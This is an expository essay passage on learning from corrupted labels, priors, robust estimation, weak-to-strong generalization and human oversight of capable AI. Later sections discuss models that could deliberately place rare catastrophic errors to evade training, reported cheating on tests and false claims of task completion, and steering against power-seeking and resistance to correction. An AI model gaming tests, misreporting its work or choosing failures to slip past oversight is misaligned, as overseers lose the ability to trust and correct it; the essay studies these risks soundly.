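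Two priors can even give similar results for nearly all samples but different results for the one observed. Suppose the plumage rule matches all 1,000 labels and the correct rule matches 600. If each label was reversed independently with probability 0.4, each of the 400 labels on which the rules differ favours the plumage rule by 0.6 to 0.4. Together they favour it by 1.5⁴⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁰ to one. Under the uniform prior over patterns with at most 400 reversals, the pattern with no reversals is as likely as the one that reverses all the phalarope labels, so the labels don't favour either rule.

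### Exchanging truth and error

The failure of the uniform prior over all patterns is one case of a more general result. Let c be a possible correct rule and s a flip pattern. Let c̄ be the rule that gives every photograph the opposite label from c, and s̄ the pattern that reverses exactly the labels that s leaves alone. Reversing a label twice restores it, so the pairs (c, s) and (c̄, s̄) produce the same observed labels.

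Suppose a prior always gives (c, s) and (c̄, s̄) the same probability. If one of these pairs could have produced the observed labels, so could the other, and any photograph x that shows a male under one pair shows a female under the other. Among all the pairs that could have produced the labels, those in which x shows a male therefore have the same total probability as those in which x shows a female, so the posterior probability that x shows a male is 1/2 whatever labels are observed.

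The proof holds for any number of examples and also covers photographs outside the sample. It applies even to priors that look quite informative. Suppose the designers consider all error rates from 0 to 1 equally likely, with errors independent given the rate, and each rule as likely as its opposite. If a simple rule then fits all 1,000 labels, they can conclude that the labels are almost all right or almost all wrong, but not which.

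A limit of 40% on the total error rate breaks the symmetry for the dataset as a whole but may leave it intact for part of the data. Suppose the eider labels are known to be correct, while the phalarope labels are either all right or all wrong. Both possibilities satisfy the limit. If the prior gives them equal probability, the posterior probability that any given phalarope label is right is still 1/2. To learn about phalaropes, the designers need a reason to trust people's judgement of phalaropes in particular.

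### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) uses the same kind of reversal to prove an impossibility result about agents that learn from rewards. In one example, a household robot discovers that it gets the highest possible reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. The robot can't tell whether showers are really that valuable.

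In Everitt and colleagues' model, each state of the world has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent sees a reading that may differ from it. The true rewards may take any values in that range, and the readings may depend on the state and its true reward in any way. The agent's regret is how much true reward it loses compared with an agent that knows which world it is in. They prove that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret any agent could suffer.

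For any world, there is a mirror world in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that all the readings stay the same. The agent therefore behaves identically in both. If it collects a total true reward of G over t steps in the original, it collects t − G in the mirror world. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any behaviour could achieve in the original. The highest total in the mirror world is then t − m, so the agent's regrets in the two worlds are

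M − G and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.

The two add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least (M − m)/2. Choosing the world where M − m is largest gives the theorem.

Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, because if any corruption is possible, the readings have no connection with the true rewards. The natural response is to limit the corruption and give the agent a prior, so they consider much easier worlds. In these, only a few states have false readings, the agent can move around freely and stay where it likes, and high true rewards are common. The agent is Bayesian, uses the readings only as evidence, and tries to maximise the expected true reward.

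It can still do almost as badly as possible. After visiting every state, the agent settles in the one with the highest expected true reward. But there is another permitted world with exactly the same readings, in which that state has the lowest reward and some other state the highest. Two false readings are enough to make the difference. With ten states that might be corrupt, the agent loses 0.9 of a possible 1 at every step. (The proof requires that the prior leaves the agent with a single favourite state in some world. Nearly all priors do, although some very uniform ones may not.)

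This theorem is about a Bayesian agent's worst case. No other agent does better on average over the Bayesian agent's prior, so the theorem is no objection to someone who trusts that prior. But it shows that if the prior is wrong, even a tight limit on the number of corrupt states doesn't protect the agent.

Everitt and colleagues find that an agent can do better if it can learn about a state without being in it. If at most q states give false readings and the agent can observe the reward of the shower state from more than 2q states, most of the readings are correct. This requires faults that depend on where the agent is, not on what it evaluates. A broken sensor may behave this way, but a human supervisor with a mistaken view of showers would give the same wrong answer wherever the agent was.

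### Preferences and mistakes

Preferring the simpler of two theories that fit the data, as scientists often do, does not always supply the missing prior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this preference is not enough to infer what people want from what they do. In this problem, behaviour is a corrupted record of preferences because people make mistakes.

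Suppose we model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Even if an observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, any reward function fits, because some planner would turn it into the observed behaviour. A man who buys lottery tickets every week may want money and overestimate his chances, or he may enjoy the tickets for their own sake. He may even want to be poor and consistently do the opposite of what would achieve that.

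Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. Three absurd explanations come close to this minimum:

- The person wants nothing and behaves this way regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do and plans perfectly.
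- The person wants to avoid everything they do and always fails.

Any explanation (p, R) also has a reversed version, in which the reward function is negated and the planner negates it back. The reversed version predicts the same behaviour and needs only a short extra instruction, so a preference for simplicity barely distinguishes what a person wants from the exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones because it has to specify each bias in detail, including, for instance, why irrelevant numbers affect the price people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. They present this claim as a conjecture and support it with evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between individuals, and with the order of questions.

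Program length depends on the programming language, and in some contrived languages the realistic explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as negation are short. Even a short instruction could matter, because if an explanation's probability halves with each additional bit, ten extra bits make it about 1,000 times less likely. Their argument limits this difference but doesn't guarantee that it favours the right explanation.

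Critics have also objected that the argument proves too much. One can reverse parts of a physical theory so that the changes cancel out, yet nobody concludes that simplicity is useless in physics. A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, replies that two theories of gravity with identical predictions are interchangeable in practice. But someone who wants to help the lottery player can't treat the explanations as interchangeable, because helping him means giving him money under one explanation and taking it away under another.

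People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share beliefs about which preferences and mistakes are plausible, which they call normative assumptions, and that these do not come from observed behaviour alone. Machine learning researchers commonly assume that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. This works for occasional slips but fails for recurring biases, because a mistake that someone makes every time looks like a preference.

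A simplicity prior has the same weakness when labels are corrupted. If the annotators have mislabelled all the phalaropes, the simplest explanation is that the plumage rule is correct and there are no errors. The true explanation requires both a more complicated rule and a misconception among the annotators, so the prior favours the false one. The people running the survey are still in a better position than someone inferring preferences, because they can have a few of the birds examined.

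### The worst case as a prior

If every prior needs outside justification, designers might prefer a worst-case guarantee, which doesn't use a prior. Such a guarantee is still closely related to average risk under a prior. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) lists a learner's risk for each possible truth, and treats the highest risk and the average under a prior as two ways to summarize that list.

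The prior has to cover the correct rule as well as the corruption. If the correct rule c were known, a learner could simply return it and ignore the data. So let π be a prior over pairs (c, κ) of a correct rule and a corruption rule, and write error(A; c, κ) for the average error of learner A when that pair is the true one. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann first proved in 1928 for games with two players, gives

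min over A of max over (c, κ) of error(A; c, κ) = max over π of min over A of E over (c, κ) ~ π of error(A; c, κ).

The left side is the best worst-case guarantee. The right side is the lowest average error a learner can achieve when it knows the prior and that prior is the least favourable one, meaning the one that makes learning as hard as possible. The right side is never larger than the left. For the two to be equal, it is enough that there are finitely many pairs and possible learners, and that the learner may choose at random between strategies, with its error averaged over that choice. Similar results hold for infinite sets under additional technical conditions.

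Blanc uses the theorem to construct learners with the smallest possible worst-case error. With the theorem, he only has to show that for every prior over targets, some hypothesis does well on average. This is easier than finding one hypothesis that does well for every target, because the hypothesis may depend on the prior. His version requires a loss that is linear in the hypothesis and a set of hypotheses that includes all mixtures of its members.

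Take the two targets that differ only on the photograph x*. Suppose x* makes up 20% of the clean distribution and the adversary can reverse at most 10% of all labels. The least favourable prior gives each target a probability of 1/2 and always uses the same corruption rule, which reverses each label at x* with probability 1/2. The labels at x* are then evenly split under either target, so the learner's expected error is half of 0.2, or 0.1, whatever it answers there. This equals the worst-case error of a learner that tosses a coin at x*, as the theorem implies.

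The next table keeps the same corruption rule and changes the probability of the target that makes x* male.

| Probability that x* is male | Best answer on average | Its expected error | Its worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Any | 0.10 | From 0.10 (coin toss) to 0.20 (fixed answer) |
| 0.7 | "Male" | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | "Male" | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 1 | "Male" | 0 | 0.20 |

The expected error is highest at 0.5, so that prior is the least favourable. Under this prior, every answer is equally good on average, but only the coin toss also has the lowest worst-case error. Knowing the least favourable prior is therefore not always enough to find the most robust learner.

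If the learner must give a fixed answer, its worst-case error is 0.2, but its best expected error under the least favourable prior is still 0.1, so the two sides of the theorem differ by a factor of two.

Van Rooyen and Williamson use a bound from Lucien Le Cam that also covers truths that produce similar but not identical data. For x*, the lower bound on the error is 0.05, half the exact value. The bound falls as the two data distributions become less similar.

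In the Arctic survey, with a corruption limit of 40%, the least favourable prior gives the correct rule and the plumage rule probability 1/2 each and reverses half the phalarope labels at random. The expected and worst-case errors are then both 0.2. Few people who know about annotators or birds would believe this prior, which assumes that the most confusing corruption occurred. It also gives no weight to corruptions above 40%, because the worst-case guarantee doesn't cover them.

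A designer can want the guarantee without believing the least favourable prior, because a learner with a worst-case error of 0.1 has an expected error of at most 0.1 under every prior over the permitted pairs. But if the designer has good reason to think that x* is male with probability 0.9, the coin toss has an expected error of 0.1, compared with 0.02 for a fixed answer. Whether to accept the larger error depends on how much the designer trusts the 0.9.

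## Priors in use, tested on human labelling errors

Training on imperfect labels requires an assumption about how the labels go wrong, and no such assumption is neutral. Some assumptions fit human mistakes better than others, and different assumptions can lead to very different conclusions from the same few labels.

### Ten labellers and one question

Suppose ten labellers look at a photograph and say whether the bird is male. Seven say yes and three say no. Each labeller is wrong 30% of the time, and yes and no seemed equally likely before anyone answered.

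The most common prior treats labellers' errors as independent. Suppose each labeller is right 70% of the time. A given set of seven yeses and three noes then has probability 0.7⁷ × 0.3³ if the bird is male and 0.3⁷ × 0.7³ if it is female. The ratio is (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to one, so if both sexes were equally likely beforehand, the probability of a male is about 97%. The three noes cancel three of the yeses, and each of the four remaining yeses multiplies the odds by 7/3. If 70 of 100 labellers said yes, 40 yeses would remain and the odds would exceed 10¹⁴ to one.

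But suppose there is also a 30% chance that the labellers share a misconception that reverses what they tend to say, so that each is wrong 70% of the time. Seven yeses would then be evidence of a female. The vote doesn't show whether the misconception exists, because this result is just as likely with it as without it. The probability of a male is therefore

0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.03 ≈ 0.69.

With unlimited labellers, we would know for certain which answer labellers favour, so the 0.97 would become 1 and the 0.03 would become 0. The result would then be 70%, and more answers could not raise it.

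The ceiling exists because the labellers share their errors. It equals the designers' confidence that there is no misconception, so to be 99% sure of the answer they must be 99% sure there is no misconception. The misconception also raises each labeller's overall error rate from 30% to 42% (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), but this would not create a ceiling if the errors were independent. With independent errors at that rate, the probability that the answer is yes would be 78% if seven of ten labellers said yes, and the odds would be about 400,000 to one if 70 of 100 did.

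### A separate error rate for each annotator

Some annotators are more accurate than others, so a single error rate does not describe them all. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate a separate rate for each person without knowing any of the true answers. They had patient records in mind, where many entries contain measurement errors.

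Their method starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote. It then estimates how often each annotator departs from that guess, gives the more reliable ones more weight, and repeats until the answers stop changing. The weights can overturn a majority. An annotator who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of their chosen answer by 9, while one who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by only 1.5. Five of the weaker annotators together contribute 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, so the stronger one outvotes them. Later versions train a classifier at the same time, and put a prior on each annotator's rates so that someone isn't judged perfect on the basis of a few labels.

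All of this assumes that annotators err independently once the true answer is fixed. Suppose nine of the survey's annotators believe that bright birds are male, and the tenth, who can recognise phalaropes, disagrees with them on all 400 phalaropes. The method starts from the majority and finds that the nine never err and that she errs 40% of the time, so it ignores her labels. A better starting guess would not help much, because if errors are independent, 400 mistakes by one person are far more probable than 400 mistakes by each of nine people, and more photographs widen the gap.

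*Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) adds differences between items, since some are harder than others and some separate good raters from bad ones more sharply. It also allows for guessing. The model can therefore account for everyone doing worse on distant birds, but it can't detect a misconception that the raters share, because their agreement makes the item look easy. Rating models can also help improve annotation guidelines by showing patterns in the disagreements. The tenth annotator might be useful here, because her disagreements all concern one species, a pattern that a supervisor should want to investigate but couldn't see from the final labels alone.

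### Allowing for a model that is slightly wrong

Bayesian statisticians have long had ways to allow for data points that their main model does not describe. In 1968, George Box and George Tiao gave each observation a small chance of coming from a much wider distribution than the rest. Suppose eiders weigh about 2.1 kilograms, give or take 0.2, and one entry in the records is 21. A model that lets 5% of entries fall anywhere between 0 and 50 kilograms classifies this one as an error, so it barely affects the estimated average. But if the scale adds 10% to every weight, no entry stands out and the model does not correct the error.

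A more recent method, coarsening, discounts the whole dataset slightly rather than a few points heavily. Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson proposed it in 2019. It assumes only that the observed data lie close to data that the model could have produced. In practice, this roughly means raising the likelihood to the power α/(α + n), where n is the number of observations and α expresses how much one trusts the model. The n observations then count as nα/(α + n) observations, which is always less than α.

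With α = 2.5, seven yeses out of ten give a 66% probability of a male. If 70% of labellers keep saying yes, the probability approaches 70% as their number grows, the same ceiling that the possible misconception produced. With α = 10, the ceiling would be 97%. Choosing α therefore means deciding how much to believe a unanimous or near-unanimous crowd, and the crowd's answers don't determine that. Coarsening also only weakens the evidence, so it doesn't suit a designer who suspects a misconception strongly enough to treat seven yeses as a reason to answer no.

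Designers who can't agree on a single probability for the misconception can use a set of priors, Γ, and judge a learner by the member of the set under which it does worst:

min over A of max over π in Γ of E over (c, κ) ~ π of error(A; c, κ).

If Γ contains one prior, the criterion is expected robustness. If Γ contains every prior over the permitted pairs, the criterion is ordinary worst-case robustness. Most useful sets lie between these two. If the designers agree only that the probability of a misconception is between 0 and 30%, then after seven yeses the probability of a male is between 69% and 97%, and a learner that answers "male" is wrong with probability at most 31%. If they extend the range to 50%, the set includes a prior under which the vote is uninformative, and the learner can't guarantee an error probability below 50%.

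| Prior | 7 of 10 say yes | 70 of 100 say yes | Unlimited labellers, 70% say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors at 30% | 97% | Over 99.9% | 100% |
| Independent errors at 42% | 78% | Over 99.9% | 100% |
| 30% chance of a shared misconception | 69% | 70% | 70% |
| Coarsened, α = 2.5 | 66% | 70% | 70% |
| Misconception with a chance of 0 to 30% | 69% to 97% | 70% to 100% | 70% to 100% |

"Male" is the more probable label in every row, so the choice of prior hardly matters for a routine label. It matters a great deal to someone who will act only when 90% sure. If the prior treats errors as independent, that person can become sure enough by hiring more labellers, but no number of labellers is enough if the prior includes a 30% chance of a misconception.

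### When the mistake is as simple as the truth

Many learners are also biased towards simple rules. One exact version of this bias adds the length of a rule's description to the length of a list of the labels it gets wrong, and picks the rule with the shortest total. When a faulty program reverses 40% of the survey's 1,000 labels at random, listing the exceptions to the correct rule takes about 971 bits (yes-or-no digits). The plumage rule disagrees with about 480 labels, and listing those takes about 999 bits. The correct rule therefore has the shorter total unless its description is more than 28 bits longer than the plumage rule's. With 10,000 photographs, that margin grows to 280 bits.

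A simplicity prior works well when labelling errors are random, because random errors have no description shorter than a list. When the annotators share the belief about bright birds, the simplest explanation of the labels is the false one. The correct rule explains them only with an extra clause, "but the annotators went by brightness". That clause adds the same few dozen bits for a thousand photographs as for a million, so the correct explanation stays slightly longer however much data arrives.

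A learner trained on human labels can learn either the true rule or a rule that predicts what the annotators would say. The second rule takes a long description if the annotators' mistakes have many unrelated causes, such as glare, tiredness and misread instructions, so a learner that prefers short rules may find the true one first. But people also make regular mistakes that can be described in a sentence. The two rules are then about equally simple, and the learner favours the wrong one because it fits the labels better.

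The same difficulty arises in inferring what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour is not enough to work out what they want. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that simple models of random mistakes are good enough for narrow tasks such as driving, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

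Christiano points out that making the model more accurate, the usual way to improve one, doesn't help here. A perfectly accurate model of the survey's annotators would repeat their mistake of labelling every bright phalarope as male. To do better than people, a system needs a model of their mistakes to determine which parts of their behaviour to copy and which to discard. He doubts such a model would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour.

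Training a neural network does not exactly favour short descriptions either. In *Learning the prior* (2020), Christiano notes that a network may end up with the smallest weights, or with whatever solution its training procedure reaches most easily, and calls this a "somewhat strange prior". He proposes using people's beliefs instead. People would judge a random sample of the new questions, and a network would learn to predict their judgements on the rest. People, not the network, would then apply what was learned from old data to a new kind of question. If there is too much old data for anyone to read, the system would search for a written summary that people find plausible and that helps them predict the data.

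In the comments on the post, Christiano says his main reservation is that this seems really hard, since a good enough summary might have to look much like the network's own weights. The network will also learn people's errors. For example, if a person believes that bright birds are male, they will apply that belief to the new questions, and the network will learn it from their answers.

### Practising on simulated corruption

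Designers can also corrupt clean data themselves and tune the learner until it copes. The corruptions they simulate then act as the prior. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* applies a version of this to systems that go on learning from user feedback. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) suppose that each new example is false with a fixed probability, and that the attacker chooses it after watching everything the learner has done so far. They tune the learner's settings on many simulated datasets to minimise the average of

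loss on clean data + κ × an upper bound on the loss under attack,

where κ sets how much protection is worth. So the designers average over datasets but assume the worst about the attacker. Bose and colleagues work this out for estimating an average and for simple linear classifiers.

The simplest example shows how the choice of defence depends on the simulated data. The learner keeps a running estimate of an average, and one available defence constantly pulls that estimate towards zero. Suppose 10% of the reports are false and may take any value from −10 to 10. If the true average is 0, an attacker can push the undefended estimate to 1 in the long run. A pull that halves the estimate also halves this error, and it adds no error when there is no attack. A designer who had simulated only datasets with averages near zero would therefore choose a strong pull. On a new dataset with a true average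 of 4, the same pull gives an estimate of 2 even without an attacker. This error of 2 is larger than the 1.4 that an attacker could cause if the learner had no defence.

Research on corrupted test images has examined more directly what happens when a system is tuned on one family of corruptions and tested on another, though it offers only an analogy because the training labels are correct. In *Using learned optimizers to make models robust to input noise*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) tuned a training procedure so that the classifiers it produced would be robust to seven kinds of image corruption, then tested it on two other kinds. The tuned procedure improved results for frosted-glass blur but not for fog. Metz and colleagues suggest that the available corruptions differ too much for easy transfer.

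In a larger study, *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) compared popular methods that add altered copies of images to the training data. They tested the methods on Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark of 15 corruption types and on a new benchmark they built from ten types that look as unlike the original 15 as possible. An ordinary classifier had similar error rates on the two, 58.1% on the old benchmark and 57.7% on the new, but all the methods did worse on the new one. Patch Gaussian, which adds patches of random noise, had an error rate of 49.3% on the old benchmark and 56.6% on the new, so its advantage over the ordinary classifier shrank from about nine percentage points to about one.

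Transfer depended on whether the training images resembled the test images. Overlaying shifted copies of a picture helped with motion blur, which looks similar, even though the classifier was not trained on blur. Methods that used a wide variety of alterations transferred better. One of them, AugMix, was still about five points ahead of the ordinary classifier on the new benchmark. Mintun and colleagues recommend excluding some dissimilar types of corruption from tuning and using them only for the final test.

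If labels behave in the same way, training on random flips should prepare a learner for other scattered errors but do little against misconceptions. This would fit Zhu and Kang's finding that a correction designed for independent errors did not consistently improve results on real annotators' mistakes. Training on a wider range of simulated errors should help, but designers can only simulate misconceptions they have thought of, and the most troublesome are the ones they hold themselves.

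### Strong students with weak teachers

A capable learner might overcome errors in its training labels even if nobody models those errors. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023 and called the effect weak-to-strong generalization. They wanted to know whether people could usefully supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small language model in place of the people.

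They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. A much larger model then learned from these labels alone. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels. The result is usually expressed as the performance gap recovered:

(student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, its student 75% and the large model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. In language tasks where a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for keeping its own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. In predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, training without this term recovered only about a tenth.

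This is probably because the large model had already learned the relevant concepts from its general training, so even poor labels could point it to the right one. The small model's mistakes were also a less natural pattern to copy. Burns and colleagues warned that future models might imitate human mistakes more easily.

A theorem that Moses Charikar and two colleagues proved in 2024 shows what the improvement depends on. Suppose the student's possible answers form a convex set, meaning that it contains every average of its members, and that this set includes the truth. The student picks the member closest to the teacher's labels. If one measures all distances as average squared differences, then

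student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit,

where the misfit is the distance between the student's answers and the teacher's labels. The proof is geometrical. The line from the student to the teacher and the line from the student to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, so a version of Pythagoras's theorem applies. The student is guaranteed to improve on the teacher by at least as much as it fails to reproduce what the teacher said.

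In the Arctic survey, the mistaken annotators are the teacher and have an error of 0.4. A student that can express the plumage rule fits their labels exactly, so the misfit is zero and the theorem guarantees no improvement. A student that can express only the correct rule, with any confidence from 50% to 100%, settles on 60% because that rule agrees with 60% of the labels. Its misfit is 0.24 and its error is 0.4 − 0.24 = 0.16. If it always gives the answer to which it assigns the higher probability, it labels every bird correctly. The second student succeeds because it can't represent the mistake. More capable models can represent more mistakes, so it is not obvious that capability alone makes it easier to overcome labelling errors.

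Theory and experiments from 2025 also link the gains to differences between student and teacher. Marko Medvedev and colleagues proved that even a simple network can outperform the smaller network that taught it if training stops early, but that its gain is limited. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that students gain more when their teacher's knowledge differs from their own, and that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. If that trend continues, AI systems will be less useful for correcting one another.

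An older experiment shows that a classifier's systematic errors can teach another network useful features. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained an image classifier briefly, to an accuracy of 63%, and had it label 50,000 pictures. He kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong and trained a new network on them with their wrong labels. The new network still reached 49.7% on ordinary test images with ten classes, where chance is 10%, because the wrong labels had taught it the features that the first classifier used. A published reply to Wallace gives the example of a classifier that associates green backgrounds with frogs. It may label a horse on grass as a frog, and this mislabelled horse teaches the association to the next network. The association helps that network recognise many real frogs, but it also passes on the tendency to mistake horses on grass for frogs.

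In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues described a problem in applying any of this to AI safety research. Calculating the performance gap recovered requires correct labels, which don't exist for tasks that nobody can check reliably. For those tasks, one has to predict how a model will generalise without being able to measure it. They add that AI research agents already optimise weak-to-strong methods against this metric, which people devised. If agents later devise their own metrics, an unnoticed flaw in a metric will spread to all the work that relies on it.

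### Could a capable model choose where its errors fall?

The same disagreement about priors divides researchers who plan to have people oversee AI systems more capable than themselves. Some expect human errors to be mostly unstructured, because a large group of reviewers makes many different mistakes. In Rolnick and colleagues' experiments, accuracy hardly fell until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one. On this view, slightly biased ratings should produce a slightly worse system. Others accept that some human errors are systematic but expect strong models to generalize past them, as GPT-4 partly did with its weak teacher's errors. Some also hope that training on a growing range of tasks with checkable answers will improve a model's judgement on tasks without them, since models already write well even though no formula defines good writing.

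Bowkis and colleagues are not persuaded by the last argument, because people can tell good writing from bad, so models have had reliable feedback on it. They worry about tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what a large body of experiments implies about the safety of a new model.

The alignment team at UK AISI raises a different concern in its research agenda. Mathematical guarantees for training methods usually cover good behaviour in all but a small fraction ε of cases. Standard learning theory treats the failures as random, but a sufficiently advanced model might be able to choose them. Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers, 1% of them wrong, and ten of the answers matter. If the errors are random, there is about a 90% chance that all ten are right, but a system that chooses its errors can get all ten wrong using only 10 of its 100 errors.

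A system can choose to fail in a way that training is unlikely to catch, even if it can't tell whether it is being tested. In a comment on *Learning the prior*, Daniel Kokotajlo describes a model that learns from N examples and then answers ten times as many questions from the same pool. It could answer each question catastrophically at random with probability 1/(10N). It would then have a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers during training and a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that training on representative examples guarantees only average quality, and that rare failures need a separate remedy.

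Errors can do disproportionate harm even if nobody chooses them. Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors*, also by Christiano, considers a system trained to determine whether the number of primes up to 8,000 is odd or even. Its trainers split the range in half, check that the answers for the two halves are consistent with the answer for the whole, pick one half at random and repeat, until they reach a single number they can check by hand. If the system is wrong only about whether 1 is prime, its answer for the full range is wrong but consistent with its other answers, so the trainers have one chance in 8,000 of finding the mistake. Since nobody can say much about when a learner will err, Christiano argues for designs that survive a few errors in the worst possible places.

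Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors can also become harder to find without the system intending it, because training and review remove the mistakes that people notice. Suppose an agent's research contains 100 errors, half conspicuous and half subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the conspicuous ones and 10% of the subtle ones. After one round of review, 5 conspicuous errors and 45 subtle ones remain, so the share that is subtle has risen from 50% to 90%. The work now looks much better, and a reviewer who judges it by the number of visible mistakes will trust it too much.

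Current models already produce misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite reports from the models' developers, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. Many of these errors are still easy to catch, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to become less obvious as the tasks become harder to check.

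They also describe a research version of the ten labellers. An AI system produces ten papers, each concluding that its successor is safe, and all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Suppose each paper is certain to be favourable if the successor is safe, and has a 30% chance of being favourable if it is not. If the mistakes are independent, ten favourable papers shift even odds to about 170,000 to one. But suppose instead that there is a 30% chance that the shared theory is wrong and makes every paper favourable regardless of the truth, and that the papers are otherwise always right. Starting from the same even odds, ten favourable papers then give only a 77% probability that the successor is safe, and a thousand more would not change it. Agents that share their training and weights are likely to share more assumptions than human researchers do, and some of these may be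 hard to identify.

The two sides rely on evidence about different kinds of error. In experiments with random labels, and in most of those with weak teachers, the mistakes do not depend on what the student does. These experiments are good evidence about ordinary annotators who label a dataset once, but provide little evidence about a system that is rewarded in training for passing repeated human review. Some of the evidence for existing oversight methods may also be weaker than it seemed. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed earlier experiments in which simple methods had appeared to work, and found that the human evaluators probably benefited from knowing things that the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

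One response is to build the worst case into the oversight procedure. In a debate, one AI system argues for a claim, another argues against it, and a human judge answers questions. UK AISI suggests letting the opponent overwrite the judge's answers to a small fraction ε of all possible questions. If both systems play perfectly, the claim's defender can win only with an argument that holds up under any set of errors of that size. By design, a claim that depends on a few human judgements will fail.

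A reader of that proposal worried that true claims would fail as well. Questions about any one topic are a tiny fraction of all questions, so the opponent could use the entire error allowance on them. If fewer than one question in a hundred concerns phalaropes, an allowance of 1% is enough to overwrite everything the judge knows about them. UK AISI's suggested way of choosing ε reflects this difficulty. Designers would increase ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then reduce it slightly. This gives the largest amount of human error the procedure can assume while still making progress, which may be more or less than people actually make.

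## What worst-case protection costs and what it prevents

Increasing ε until a procedure stops being useful shows by trial how much protection it can provide. For some problems, one can calculate in advance the loss in performance that protection causes. The simplest such problem is estimating the centre of a normal distribution, where the choice is between the mean and the median.

### The mean and the median

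Suppose the observations have a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown centre. The mean of n clean observations has a variance of 1/n.

The median is the value with half the observations on each side. The share of observations below the true centre is 1/2 on average, but it varies between samples with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). The normal density at the centre is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so moving a small distance t away from the centre changes the share below by about 0.4t. To make up for a typical surplus of 1/(2√n), the median has to move by √(2π)/(2√n). Squaring this gives

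variance of the median ≈ π/(2n) ≈ 1.57/n.

On clean data, the median therefore needs about 57% more examples than the mean for the same precision.

Now suppose that 10% of the observations come from Huber's arbitrary distribution Q. They do most harm if they all lie on one side, say far to the right. Half of all observations lie below the median, and those are all clean, so the median is at the distance x from the true centre that satisfies

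0.9 Φ(x) = 0.5,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. This gives Φ(x) = 0.556 and x ≈ 0.14. Moving the bad observations further out makes no difference to the median. The mean shifts by a tenth of their distance, so its bias has no limit. (An adversary who can choose which observations to replace would move the lowest tenth to the far right. The equation is then Φ(x) − 0.1 = 0.5, and the median's bias is about 0.25.)

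No estimator can guarantee a bias below 0.14, because of the same two-truths argument that limits classifiers. Two normal distributions with centres 0.28 apart have a total variation distance of 1/9, which equals η/(1 − η) at η = 0.1, the largest difference that added data can hide. The data could then look the same under either centre, so the best estimate is halfway between them, 0.14 from each.

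The full 57% is rarely necessary. Huber's 1964 compromise uses observations within a cut-off distance of the estimate as they are and treats any further away as if they lay at the cut-off. A common cut-off is 1.345 standard deviations.

| Estimator | Extra clean examples needed | Worst bias with 10% contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | None | Unlimited |
| Huber's compromise | 5% | 0.18 |
| Median | 57% | 0.14 |

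Most of the protection therefore costs very little. The remaining improvement, from 0.18 to 0.14, costs ten times as much as the first step.

Whether the protection helps depends on which errors occur. In the eider example, the weights have a mean of 2.1 kilograms and a standard deviation of 0.2. If a misplaced decimal point turns a tenth of the entries into 21, the mean rises by 1.9 kilograms and the median by only 28 grams. If an assistant instead skips a tenth of the birds and writes down 2.3 kilograms for each, the mean rises by 20 grams and the median again by 28. The median has the lower worst-case bias, but the mean is more accurate with this second kind of error and needs fewer birds for the same precision.

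Protection can also help when nobody is choosing the errors. If a tenth of the observations have the right centre but ten times the usual standard deviation, the mean and the median are both unbiased, but the mean needs almost six times as many examples to be equally accurate, because a few extreme values dominate its variance.

### Steering a language model with corrupted examples

Averages of this kind also help control language models. In contrastive steering, engineers collect pairs of responses, one that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't. They record the model's internal activations (long lists of numbers) for each response, then subtract the average for the responses without the behaviour from the average for those with it. Adding this difference, called the steering vector, to the activations during later use strengthens the behaviour, and subtracting it weakens the behaviour.

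In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) corrupted up to 40% of the training pairs in three ways. They used three models with three to seven billion parameters each and six behaviours, including power-seeking and resistance to correction, with 800 training pairs per behaviour.

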